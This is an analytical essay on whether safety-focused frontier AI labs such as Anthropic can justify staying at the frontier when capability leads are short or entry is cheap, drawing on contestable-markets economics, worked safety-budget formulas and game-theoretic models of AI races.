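# The case for safety-focused frontier AI labs when capability leads are contestable

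## The argument for staying at the frontier, and two meanings of a contestable lead

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The frontier is the level that the strongest models have reached at a given time. Some people working at the frontier say they are there because they believe advanced AI could end in catastrophe, even human extinction, and that those who take the danger seriously therefore have to build models as capable as anyone's. A safety-focused lab is a developer that gives reducing catastrophic risk as a main reason for building frontier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known example. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made an early version of the same argument.

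The case for staying at the frontier starts from the belief that powerful AI is coming no matter who builds it. On this view, a careful developer with the strongest models can do research that others cannot, use its head start to make its systems safer, and show rivals and lawmakers what good practice looks like. If it left the frontier, a less careful developer would take its place.

Much of the argument depends on how secure a place at the frontier is. A capability lead is the time a rival needs to match what the leading developer's model can do now. The same gap is called a lag when it is measured from the follower's side, starting from the first model to reach a given score. If leads last only weeks, or if any newcomer with moderate funds can reach the frontier, some of what a careful lab hopes to do there may be impossible or unnecessary.

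### Where the argument comes from

OpenAI set out the early version of this argument in its 2018 Charter. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits everyone. The company wrote that to do this effectively it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter also makes a promise that is in some tension with that "must". OpenAI feared a late race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. On this version of the argument, a safety-focused lab has to be near the frontier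 but doesn't have to reach AGI first, as long as the lab that does is careful too.

OpenAI (2025) later quoted the sentence about the cutting edge in a letter to California's attorney general, defending its plan to change its corporate structure. The principles the company issued in 2026 put less weight on AGI than the Charter did, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

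Anthropic's founders included people who had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of their reasoning. It says that a major reason for the company to exist is that safety research has to be done on frontier systems, inside an organisation that can work with large models and puts safety first. It acknowledges that such research might speed up a dangerous technology, but argues that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Even if safety turned out to be unachievable, Anthropic thought it could still collect the evidence and warn others.

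Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give the shortest version of this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training to describe the character it wants Claude to have. They argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier and not "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". They call this a calculated bet. Commercial success matters to the bet because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic influence over policy and industry norms. They also concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

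Two people who joined Anthropic in 2025 have argued the case at more length and with more doubt. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did so in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025, thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm but would like to be more certain. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence do not justify the present risk of building it, and that the only workable justification is that somebody else may build it anyway.

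Most of the record, then, concerns Anthropic, which is both the main proponent of the argument and an interested party. Karnofsky is married to the company's president and said in the interview that he is not neutral. He and Carlsmith both helped write the constitution, so the recent texts come from one small group. Investors have now heard the argument too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same prospectus closely and concluded that the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. A duty to stay competitive for the world's sake is convenient for a company. That does not refute the argument, but it is a reason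 to give extra weight to outside evidence.

### Four premises

The case rests on four premises, access, time, influence and displacement, and any of them could fail while the others held.

Access is the premise that safety research needs the strongest models. Anthropic gave four reasons for it. First, some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human ability. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles. Third, researchers have to see how a method's effects change as models grow. Fourth, if large models prove very dangerous, only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic added in a footnote that a customer's access would not be enough, because researchers who study a model's inner workings or retrain it need the model itself.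 Sam Bowman of Anthropic made a practical version of the argument in *The Checklist*, which treats a shortage of computing power or a botched training run as a threat to the safety work.

These reasons support being close to the frontier more clearly than being on it. Anthropic feared that research would be confined to systems far behind the frontier, and a lab that trails by a few months is not far behind. The company also planned to run some of its riskiest experiments, in which researchers deliberately train harmful tendencies into a model, only on models too weak to do serious damage. Open-weight models further complicate the argument because anyone can download, run and study their trained parameters. Outsiders therefore have the inside access that the argument in the footnote requires, up to the level of the best open-weight models.

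The time premise is that a leading lab can use its lead for safety work. For example, Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. A lab with a six-month lead can delay a release by two months for careful testing and still be four months ahead, but the same delay would put it behind if its rivals needed only six weeks to match it.

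A lab can use other resources for safety besides months of its lead. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic has slack because many of its best people came to work on safety. This advantage in recruitment, he said, partly makes up for the money, computing power or time that Anthropic puts into safety and a careless rival would not. He also expects many safeguards to need fewer resources as people work on them, much as solar power became cheaper with effort. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that fiercer competition might use up the slack, Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility". Carlsmith is wary of any account of Anthropic's usefulness that requires the company to accept crippling commercial losses.

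A short lead might still be worth having. Karnofsky hopes that AI systems at about human level will do much of the safety research themselves, and that a few months of their work could equal millions of years of human work. If so, the value of a lead depends on how much safety work can be done each month as well as how many months it lasts. Otherwise, a lead of a few months allows about as much safety research as humans can do in that time.

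The influence premise is that rivals and lawmakers follow a frontier developer's example. Karnofsky described several ways this could work. A lab can develop safeguards cheap enough that competitors adopt them. It can attract recruits by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on others to do the same. Its internal policies can serve as drafts for regulation. It can also publish what it learns from watching its own models in use, which may help even if no competitor changes anything.

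Anthropic said little about any of this in its 2023 essay. In *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that the company had not explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or how its founders, funders and staff would resist the incentive to speed up. Karnofsky supplied some of the missing explanation in his interview, along with an analogy from farming. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy got grocers and fast-food chains to promise to sell only cage-free eggs, and he estimated that perhaps half or more of the promises were kept. The promises spread because they were cheap to make and refusing them brought bad publicity. The episode is decent evidence that companies adopt cheap safeguards under pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure has to come from a competitor, since the campaigners did not sell eggs themselves.

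Displacement is the premise that if a careful developer left the frontier, a less careful one would take its place. Karnofsky disagrees with the many people worried about AI who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but fears being the only one to do it. He told 80,000 Hours that too many players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. These players would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, he thinks, and would find recruiting easier. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that AI development would slow only slightly, because the remaining players would take the capital and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown itself, but he does not think it would be worth having no one with those worries at the companies.

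Wiblin pointed out that the claim depends on the period. In 2019 the field's main contenders were OpenAI and DeepMind, whose leaders were more anxious about the technology then, and one company's restraint might have prompted another's. Firms with no interest in those concerns entered the field later. Karnofsky broadly agreed, but doubted that a mass withdrawal would have gained much time even in 2019.

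The argument depends heavily on displacement. A critic can accept all the other premises, and so agree that a place at the frontier is useful for safety, but still hold that the lab does more harm than good, for instance because one more strong competitor makes everybody race faster. Displacement answers this objection because leaving does not remove the harm if somebody worse would fill the gap.

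### Short leads and cheap entry

Economists call a market contestable when firms can enter and leave it without losing money on exit, so that the threat of entry disciplines the firms already there. Applied to a lead in AI, the word can mean short leads, where existing rivals can catch up in a matter of months. It can also mean cheap entry, where new firms can get in without spending much money, especially money they could not recover if they gave up.

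The two meanings are easy to confuse because they share some causes. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps established rivals close a gap and lets newcomers start more cheaply, and open-weight models do the same. But either condition can hold without the other, as some ordinary trades show.

| | Cheap entry | Costly entry |
|---|---|---|
| Short leads | Street food: the next stall copies a popular dish within days, and a new stall costs little | Mobile networks: competitors match a new tariff within weeks, but a newcomer needs masts and radio licences |
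| Long leads | Violin making: a bench and hand tools are enough to begin, but matching a master takes decades | Chip-printing machines: a challenger to the leading maker would need billions of dollars and many years |

If leads among AI developers were short and entry were cheap, many companies would have similar models and new competitors would arrive every year. If leads were short but entry were costly, a few rich companies would take turns in the lead and no new company could join them. If leads were long and entry were cheap, one lab would be far ahead of many small followers. The argument for safety-focused labs is strongest where leads are long and entry is costly, because a careful leader then has time for safety work and holds a position that few others could reach.

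The position may also shift. Karnofsky noted that some people expect an advantage in AI to compound until one company pulls away. Anthropic appears to be planning for something like this. Mowshowitz's reading is that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

Short leads threaten the time premise, because if careful testing takes longer than the lead lasts, a lab must cut the testing or fall behind. They threaten the access premise less. When models are close in capability, a lab that slips to third place still works with systems almost as strong as the best. The first questions, then, are how long leads have lasted and whether developers have used them for safety at all.

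The idea that a careful lab takes a place a careless one would otherwise fill depends on the number of places being fixed. If entry is cheap, there is no such limit, and the careless company enters anyway. Cheap entry also makes it more likely that powerful AI is "coming regardless", the condition on which the constitution's argument rests, because one lab's withdrawal would do less to stop the technology. Costly entry would not settle the matter in the lab's favour either. Karnofsky's claim is mostly about existing competitors absorbing the money and talent that a departing lab frees, which they could do even if no newcomer ever appeared. How much they would absorb, and whether they would be any less careful with it, are questions of fact.

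Cheap entry also weakens the claim that a safety-focused lab must stay at the frontier. Karnofsky argued that if others were pressing ahead, Anthropic would be wrong to give up its status as a frontier company for the sake of a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that it rewrote in 2026. This makes most sense if the status is hard to win back. A lab wouldn't need to stay if it could sit out a year, study models one step behind the best, and buy its way in again when its presence mattered. If labs that fall behind stay behind, it does have to keep up, and each expensive precaution puts its place at the frontier at risk. The strength of the argument therefore depends a good deal on what it now costs to reach the frontier, and on whether any developer that lost its place there has ever come back.

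## What contestable-markets theory says about paying for safety

Cheap entry would also limit what a careful lab can afford to do while it is at the frontier. Baumol (1982) argued in *Contestable Markets*, and more fully in a book with John Panzar and Robert Willig the same year, that firms outside a market can discipline those in it. Even a monopolist has to keep its prices down if a newcomer could easily take its customers. The same pressure makes it hard for a firm to pay for anything that its customers don't value and a newcomer could leave out, which may include some safety work.

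### How the threat of entry works

Baumol's result holds only under strict conditions. A newcomer must be able to use the same technology as the incumbent, the firm already selling, and buyers must think its product is just as good. The newcomer must also have no sunk costs, meaning that it can recover whatever it spent on entering if it leaves. Entry can still be expensive. *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* (Stiglitz, 1987) gives the example of an airline, which can resell a plane, so the plane's price is not a sunk cost, but cannot recover what it spent on advertising to attract its first passengers.

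The newcomer must also be quick enough to leave before the incumbent cuts its price. Tye (1989) treats this as a separate condition in *Infrastructure Costs and Contestability Theory*.

Suppose a monopolist has to charge $10 a unit to cover its costs, including a normal return for its investors, but charges $12. A newcomer buys the same equipment and offers the same product at $11.90. All the customers switch, and the newcomer makes $1.90 on every unit. When the monopolist eventually cuts its price, the newcomer sells the equipment for what it is worth and leaves with its profit. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. The monopolist cannot prevent it by threatening a price war, because the newcomer will be gone before one starts. It can prevent it only by charging its average cost, $10, from the beginning.

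Baumol found that when two or more firms sell the same product, the price has to fall to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. If the price is any higher, a newcomer can profit by copying one of the firms, undercutting it slightly and taking a few customers from another as well.

Baumol wrote that real markets are rarely if ever perfectly contestable, and he meant the theory mainly as a standard to compare them with. He also found a case in which free entry does damage. If demand is growing and capacity is cheaper to build in large blocks, no schedule of prices can keep newcomers out permanently, even when a single firm could supply the whole market at the lowest cost. A newcomer with no better technology can then displace the most efficient producer.

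### Why safety can look like waste

Baumol also concluded from this reasoning that a contestable market cannot contain waste in the long run, because "any unnecessary cost, like any abnormal profit, constitutes an invitation to entry". Baumol and Lee (1991), in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, added that the cause of a high price makes no difference, since a newcomer can undercut a firm that overpays its managers as easily as one that makes excessive profits.

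Careful testing of a dangerous technology benefits society, but the people it protects are mostly not the developer's customers and don't pay for it. If the customers won't pay for it either, a newcomer can profit by skipping it, just as it could by avoiding waste such as an idle factory.

The theory also casts doubt on whether a lab can pay for safety research out of its commercial revenue. Baumol and Lee describe a firm that sells three products and loses money on one of them. A newcomer can sell only the two profitable products, at slightly lower prices, and keep the money that the incumbent was using to cover the loss. A lab's safety research is like the loss-making product if it brings in no revenue of its own. Baumol and Lee also conceded that contestability does nothing to stop free riders, who use knowledge that others have paid for. When a developer publishes its safety research,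 its rivals benefit without paying for it. A safety-focused lab may want them to benefit, but it still has to fund the research.

Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992) argue in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*, a book on business ethics, that perfect competition encourages lower quality and makes it hard for firms to be socially responsible. They look to public policy on prices for a remedy. Baumol did more than any other economist to promote the theory of contestable markets, but he did not expect such markets to produce responsible companies.

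### How large a safety budget can be

The formula below illustrates how Baumol's reasoning applies to a safety budget. Its numbers are invented, and the formula does not come from Baumol or any other economist named here.

Take a developer with no direct rival that sells q units of access to its model each year. Each unit costs c to supply. The developer also has fixed costs of F a year, such as the rent on its data centres, which do not depend on how much it sells but would stop if it closed. To break even it has to charge this much per unit:

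c + F/q

If it also spends S a year on safety, its break-even price rises to:

c + (F + S)/q

Suppose q is 1 billion units, c is $2 and F is $8 billion. The developer breaks even at $10 a unit, or at $12 if it spends $2 billion a year on safety. A newcomer with an equally good model and no safety programme still breaks even at $10. By charging just under $12, it can take all the customers and earn almost $2 billion a year, the amount it saves by skipping the safety work. If the developer takes T years to respond, the newcomer gains S × T, or $1 billion for a delay of half a year.

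Sunk costs reduce the attraction, because the newcomer loses an amount K when it leaves. So does any willingness among buyers to pay for safety. If they would pay a premium of v per unit for the safer model, the newcomer has to charge v less to win them over, which costs it v × q a year. Entry pays only if:

(S − v × q) × T > K

The largest safety budget the developer can carry without inviting entry is therefore:

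S = K/T + v × q

If a newcomer would lose $5 billion if it left the market, the developer takes half a year to respond, and the buyers' premium is worth $1 billion a year, the developer can spend up to $11 billion a year on safety. If the newcomer would lose only $0.5 billion, the limit falls to $2 billion a year.

| Newcomer's loss on exit (K) | Time before the developer responds (T) | Premium from buyers (v × q) | Largest safety budget |
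|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 6 months | $1 billion a year | $11 billion a year |
| $5 billion | 1 year | $1 billion a year | $6 billion a year |
| $0.5 billion | 6 months | $1 billion a year | $2 billion a year |
| $0.5 billion | 1 month | $1 billion a year | $7 billion a year |
| Nothing | Any | $1 billion a year | $1 billion a year |
| Nothing | Any | Nothing | Nothing |

These figures are limits set by the threat of entry. A developer may run out of money, or of customers willing to pay its prices, long before it reaches those limits.

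Sunk entry costs protect the largest budgets in the table, but they protect a careless incumbent just as well. A developer protected from new entrants can spend the extra money on safety or pay it out to shareholders. It has a reason to choose safety if its customers pay for it. Finding out whether AI customers do requires looking at the developers' revenue.

A law can protect safety spending too, if it applies to newcomers. Suppose every seller has to spend $3 billion a year on safety. A newcomer can no longer save that money, so the limit in the cheap-entry case rises from $2 billion to $5 billion. A law that exempted small or recently founded firms would do the opposite, because the incumbent would bear a cost that its challengers could avoid.

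Karnofsky's point about recruitment also fits the formula. If a safety-focused lab saves $1 billion a year because people accept lower pay or do better work there, it can spend $1 billion more on safety. Newcomers also could not match the lab's costs, so one of Baumol's conditions would fail.

Established rivals limit a careful lab's safety spending more than newcomers do. A rival already at the frontier has paid the entry cost K and does not plan to leave, so K does not deter it from competing. If its model is just as good and it has enough computing power to serve the careful lab's customers, the lab can afford only the safety work that buyers pay for or the law requires of both. Short leads make this more likely, even where no newcomer could afford to enter.

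The pressure is weaker if the models are not perfect substitutes. In one version of Stiglitz's model, two firms sell somewhat different products, and both charge more than marginal cost, by an amount that depends on how readily buyers switch. If a 1 percent change in relative prices shifts relative sales by 5 percent, both firms charge 50 percent more than marginal cost. Some of that margin could pay for safety, but it also has to cover each firm's fixed costs.

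### Objections to the theory

Economists attacked Baumol's conditions as soon as the theory appeared. William Shepherd argued in 1984 that two of them conflict. The newcomer must be big enough to take all of the incumbent's customers, yet the incumbent must not react. A newcomer small enough to escape notice would put little pressure on prices. Shepherd preferred to call the theory "ultra-free entry", because the firms in it never contest anything and the newcomer simply replaces the incumbent. In *Contestability vs. Competition*, Shepherd (1995) called the assumptions extremely strict and wrote that the theory does not hold up when they are only roughly true.

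Shepherd also thought that economists had become too interested in entry. In *Concepts of Competition and Efficient Policy in the Telecommunications Sector*, he argued that potential competition usually matters much less than a firm's existing rivals. He compared an outsider with an even chance of winning 8 percent of a market to an existing firm with 4 percent that is trying to double its share. If he was right, the pressure on a lab's safety budget comes mainly from the few companies already at the frontier, and the cost of entry matters less than the table suggests.

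Other reviewers, including William Brock and Michael Spence, asked why incumbents should be slower to act than newcomers. Amavilah (2012), who went through these early reviews in *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig’s Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure*, compared the assumption that they are to a game in which one player always gets the first move.

Stiglitz showed that even a small unrecoverable entry cost can protect a monopoly. Suppose that entering costs a newcomer one dollar it cannot recover, and that the incumbent can cut its price as soon as somebody enters. The two firms would then undercut each other until the price equaled marginal cost, leaving neither with a profit. The newcomer expects to lose its dollar, so it stays out, and the incumbent keeps charging the monopoly price. The more fiercely firms would compete after entry, the less the threat of entry restrains the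 incumbent's price. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1988) returned to the subject the following year in *Potential competition, actual competition, and economic welfare*.

Having more potential entrants does not necessarily put more pressure on the incumbent, because each has to worry that the next one will take its customers. In one of Stiglitz's examples, the incumbent can change its price only at fixed intervals. With two potential entrants, both wait until shortly before the incumbent can respond, but with three, one enters at once. The example is a poor guide to any real industry because its outcome depends on whether the number of potential entrants is odd or even, but it does show that even a large number of them may not discipline the incumbent.

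Sellers of access to AI models fit Stiglitz's assumption about prices better than Baumol's. Many of them charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and they can change their prices in a day. Stiglitz thought quick responses were normal in other industries too. He noted that airlines usually cut fares soon after a competitor arrives, and that a firm can promise in its sales contracts to match any lower price. He also analyzed a case in which the incumbent takes time to respond. For short delays, his condition for keeping a newcomer out has the same form as the formula above: the newcomer's yearly profit multiplied by the delay must not exceed its sunk cost. Stiglitz discounts later profits, but this makes little difference over half a year. A discount rate of 10 percent a year raises the limit from $11 billion to about $11.25 billion.

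Baumol and Lee answered that a newcomer can sign contracts with customers, so that a price cut by the incumbent comes too late to win them back. A one-year contract would in effect make T one year, however fast the incumbent changed its prices. Stiglitz had already considered contracts and thought they could just as easily keep newcomers out. In his example, every customer signs a long contract on first entering the market. Many firms are in business, but a newcomer can compete only for customers who have just arrived, and everyone pays the monopoly price.

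Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds argued in 1983 that slight departures from Baumol's conditions could produce large departures from his results. Baumol and Lee cited contrary evidence from studies by Ioannis Kessides, and said that only evidence from actual markets could settle the question. They accepted that air travel was much less contestable than people had believed when the United States deregulated it. Martin Weitzman also raised more technical objections in 1983, and Baumol and Lee thought the later discussion had ended up somewhere between the two sides.

 

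Stiglitz's result protects a careful lab less than it first appears to. In his model, the incumbent can match a newcomer's price because both firms have the same costs. A developer with a safety budget has higher costs, so to match a careless newcomer's price for long, it would have to cut that budget or draw on its reserves. If outsiders believe it will do neither, they can expect to undercut it indefinitely, so T is no longer half a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $1 billion a year forever is worth $10 billion today, so a sunk cost of $5 billion protects only $0.5 billion a year of safety spending. With the buyers' premium added, the limit falls from $11 billion a year to $1.5 billion.

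Stiglitz describes a similar case where a newcomer with slightly lower running costs drives the incumbent out and then charges almost the same price. A firm, public commitment to safety spending can therefore make entry more attractive. The lab would be better protected if outsiders thought it would drop some precautions in a price war, but that conflicts with its focus on safety.

### Short leads where entry is costly

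Short leads do not make a market contestable in Baumol's sense. If three developers overtake one another every few months, but each has spent billions that it cannot recover, the market is still closed to almost everyone else.

Stiglitz thought that industries with fast technical change would usually be far from contestable, because most spending on research and development is sunk. A company that abandons the frontier can resell its chips but can't recover what it spent on failed experiments or on training a model that others have since surpassed. He expected such industries to look more like those the economist Joseph Schumpeter described, in which one dominant firm succeeds another and each may charge close to the monopoly price while it is ahead.

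Another of Stiglitz's models shows how the threat of entry can use up profits that could have paid for safety. A single firm owns a plant that will wear out on a known date. A rival that builds its own plant shortly before then will have the market to itself once the old one fails. To prevent this, the incumbent has to build its replacement before any rival would find it worthwhile to build one. Suppose a plant costs $6 billion, lasts three years and earns $3 billion a year before the cost of building it. Without the threat of entry, the firm would make $3 billion over the life of each plant. With the threat, and with interest rates near zero, it has to replace the plant every two years, and its profit is almost nothing. Customers don't benefit, because the price stays at the monopoly level.

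A frontier model is a little like that plant, except that it loses value when better models appear, not by wearing out. A leader that trains each new model early to hold off rivals could charge high prices and still have little money left for safety. High prices at the frontier are therefore weak evidence that a lab has money to spare.

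## What models of technology races say about leads and the number of rivals

Even a well-funded lab can run out of time. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this problem as a race in which each competitor decides how much care to give up for a better chance of finishing first. These models address how much caution a lead allows and whether adding another lab makes all the labs go faster.

### How a lead allows caution

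The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent risk of disaster.

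Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its hostility, or "enmity" in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. A team with a hostility of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with a hostility of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap d and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d, so its chance of success is at most s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − h), where h is its hostility. Cutting corners pays if:

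s − d > s × (1 − h)

This simplifies to s > d/h. The most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore:

s = d/h

If d/h is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and a hostility of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. To beat it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth just under 0.4 to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth 0.4, so it has nothing to gain. If the runner-up's capability is 0.8 instead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2.

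| | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility 0.5 | Safety 0.8, disaster risk 20% | Safety 0.2, disaster risk 80% |
| Hostility 1 | Safety 0.4, disaster risk 60% | Safety 0.1, disaster risk 90% |

The leader is equally capable and wants to avoid a disaster in all four cases. It accepts a risk of 80 or 90 percent because otherwise the runner-up would win with even less safety. This supports the worry that short leads leave a careful lab little room for caution.

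More teams usually make the race more dangerous because they bring the top two closer together. The average gap is a third of the range of capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five. Applying Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to capabilities between 0 and 2 gives these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
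|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, hostility 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, hostility 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams never lowers the risk. Information about rivals' capabilities raises it, because a team that knows a rival is close also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. One exception is that adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and those vary widely. In that case, only weak teams cut safety to improve their chances, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

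A later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, disputes the result about information. It finds that a race with public capabilities is less risky than one in which each side knows only its own, unless a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong's model fits this exception because the highest score always wins. Competitors who learn they are far apart race less hard, while those who learn they are close cut their safety sharply.

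Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is equally hostile, but their derivation uses only the runner-up's hostility. A careful lab in second place could therefore make the leader safer by being less opposed to the leader winning. OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to building AGI would have this effect. The promise would achieve little if a hostile team were close behind. If the leader is 0.1 ahead of a lab with a hostility of 0.1, and 0.15 ahead of a third team with a hostility of 1, the leader could be completely safe with only the friendly lab as a rival, but the third team limits the leader's safety to 0.15.

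### When followers give up

In Armstrong's model, no competitor drops out of the race, though a real one that is far behind might stop spending money on it. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues worked out when a follower should quit.

In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on how long it has been doing research, and no firm can speed up its work. The firm that started first therefore remains more likely to win. If the patent is valuable enough to pay for one research programme but not two, the latecomer drops out immediately, however small the head start, because it can see that the leader will be first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile.

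A follower keeps racing if it has some hope of leapfrogging the leader and becoming the favourite. It might be lucky with a preliminary discovery, or it might make progress before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues studied the effect of slow information with a model in which each firm can advance one step at low cost or two steps at more than twice that cost, and sees its rival's moves one period late. A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then advances one step at a time. When the finish is near enough, two level firms both sprint, taking two steps at a time. A follower one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes sprints, which forces the leader to sprint some of the time as well.

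For example, suppose the patent is worth $20 billion, a sprint costs $4 billion and a single step costs $1 billion. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. In equilibrium, the follower gives up 70 percent of the time, and the leader risks the slower, cheaper pace 40 percent of the time. If the follower needed three steps, it would always give up.

Both models predict that a wide gap lets the leader ease off and that close rivals race hard. The prediction that followers quit fits AI less well because it depends on the loser getting nothing, and a developer in third place can still sell access to its AI systems.

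A follower that stays in the race may also be more reckless than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In their model, a follower that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile follower that is fairly close behind cuts corners on safety to get ahead, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. Safety improvements can also backfire by making competitors willing to deploy more dangerous versions of the technology.

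People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had participants play a race between two AI companies. In each round, a player could develop safely, which cost money and moved the company forward by 1, or unsafely, which moved it forward by 1.5. Players didn't know in advance how many rounds the race would last. The company in front at the end won a prize, but it could suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often it had developed unsafely. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices, while those who fell behind kept making them.

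So a lead may make one lab more careful and its closest rival less careful. The experiment is limited evidence about catastrophe, because the setback hurt only the company that won. The result also may not apply to AI systems that make such decisions, because language models that played the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used more extreme strategies than people do.

### How long a leader can wait

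If rivals do not slow down, a leader that wants to stay first can delay for no longer than its lead.

A lab's lead limits how much progress it can lose to safety work before a rival catches up, and this loss can differ from the time the work takes. A lab that works at half speed for a year loses six months of progress. If a lab tests each model for two months while training the next one, every release comes two months late, but its lead shrinks by two months only once. If it stops training during the tests, it loses two months with every model, and a six-month lead is gone after three models.

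A leader can pause for longer without losing its lead if its rival slows down. With a six-month lead, it could pause for a year before a rival working at half its usual speed caught up. So whether rivals would slow down matters as much as the length of the lead.

Rival firms have some reason to cooperate if they fear the same disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they advance at any time, while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

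In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which they express as a single rate. Below 0.5, the firms race and cannot sustain mutual restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into either racing or restraint. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

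In that middle range, both firms do better if both show restraint, but neither can bring that about alone. When the danger is 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing from the start. By slowing down, the leader gets "only a temporary safe interval" and loses the lead.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If firms use new models internally before anyone else can see them, a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another, so the model leaves out this benefit of openness.

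In one special case, having no lead at all slows the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. A faster lab has better odds of winning a commercial prize but adds to a danger that all the labs share. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose together. Leads in AI could be short because discoveries spread or because rivals are racing at a similar pace, but only the spread of discoveries slows the race. Even then, labs can restore some of the incentive to race by publishing late or keeping part of their research private.

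### Whether one more lab speeds up the race

Critics of safety-focused labs object that even a careful lab adds a competitor to the race, and that its rivals speed up in response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what a winner would gain.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, support the objection with a model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, spreading the same total resources over more firms puts more into speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

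Gan puts numbers on the effect for the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| Labs racing | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 14.6 months | 81% |

Each lab ignores most of the danger it imposes on the others, and every extra rival gives it one more competitor whose prize it might take. A third lab shortens the period by almost ten months and a fourth by just over three. A fifth makes no difference, because four labs already put as much computing power into capability research as the model allows.

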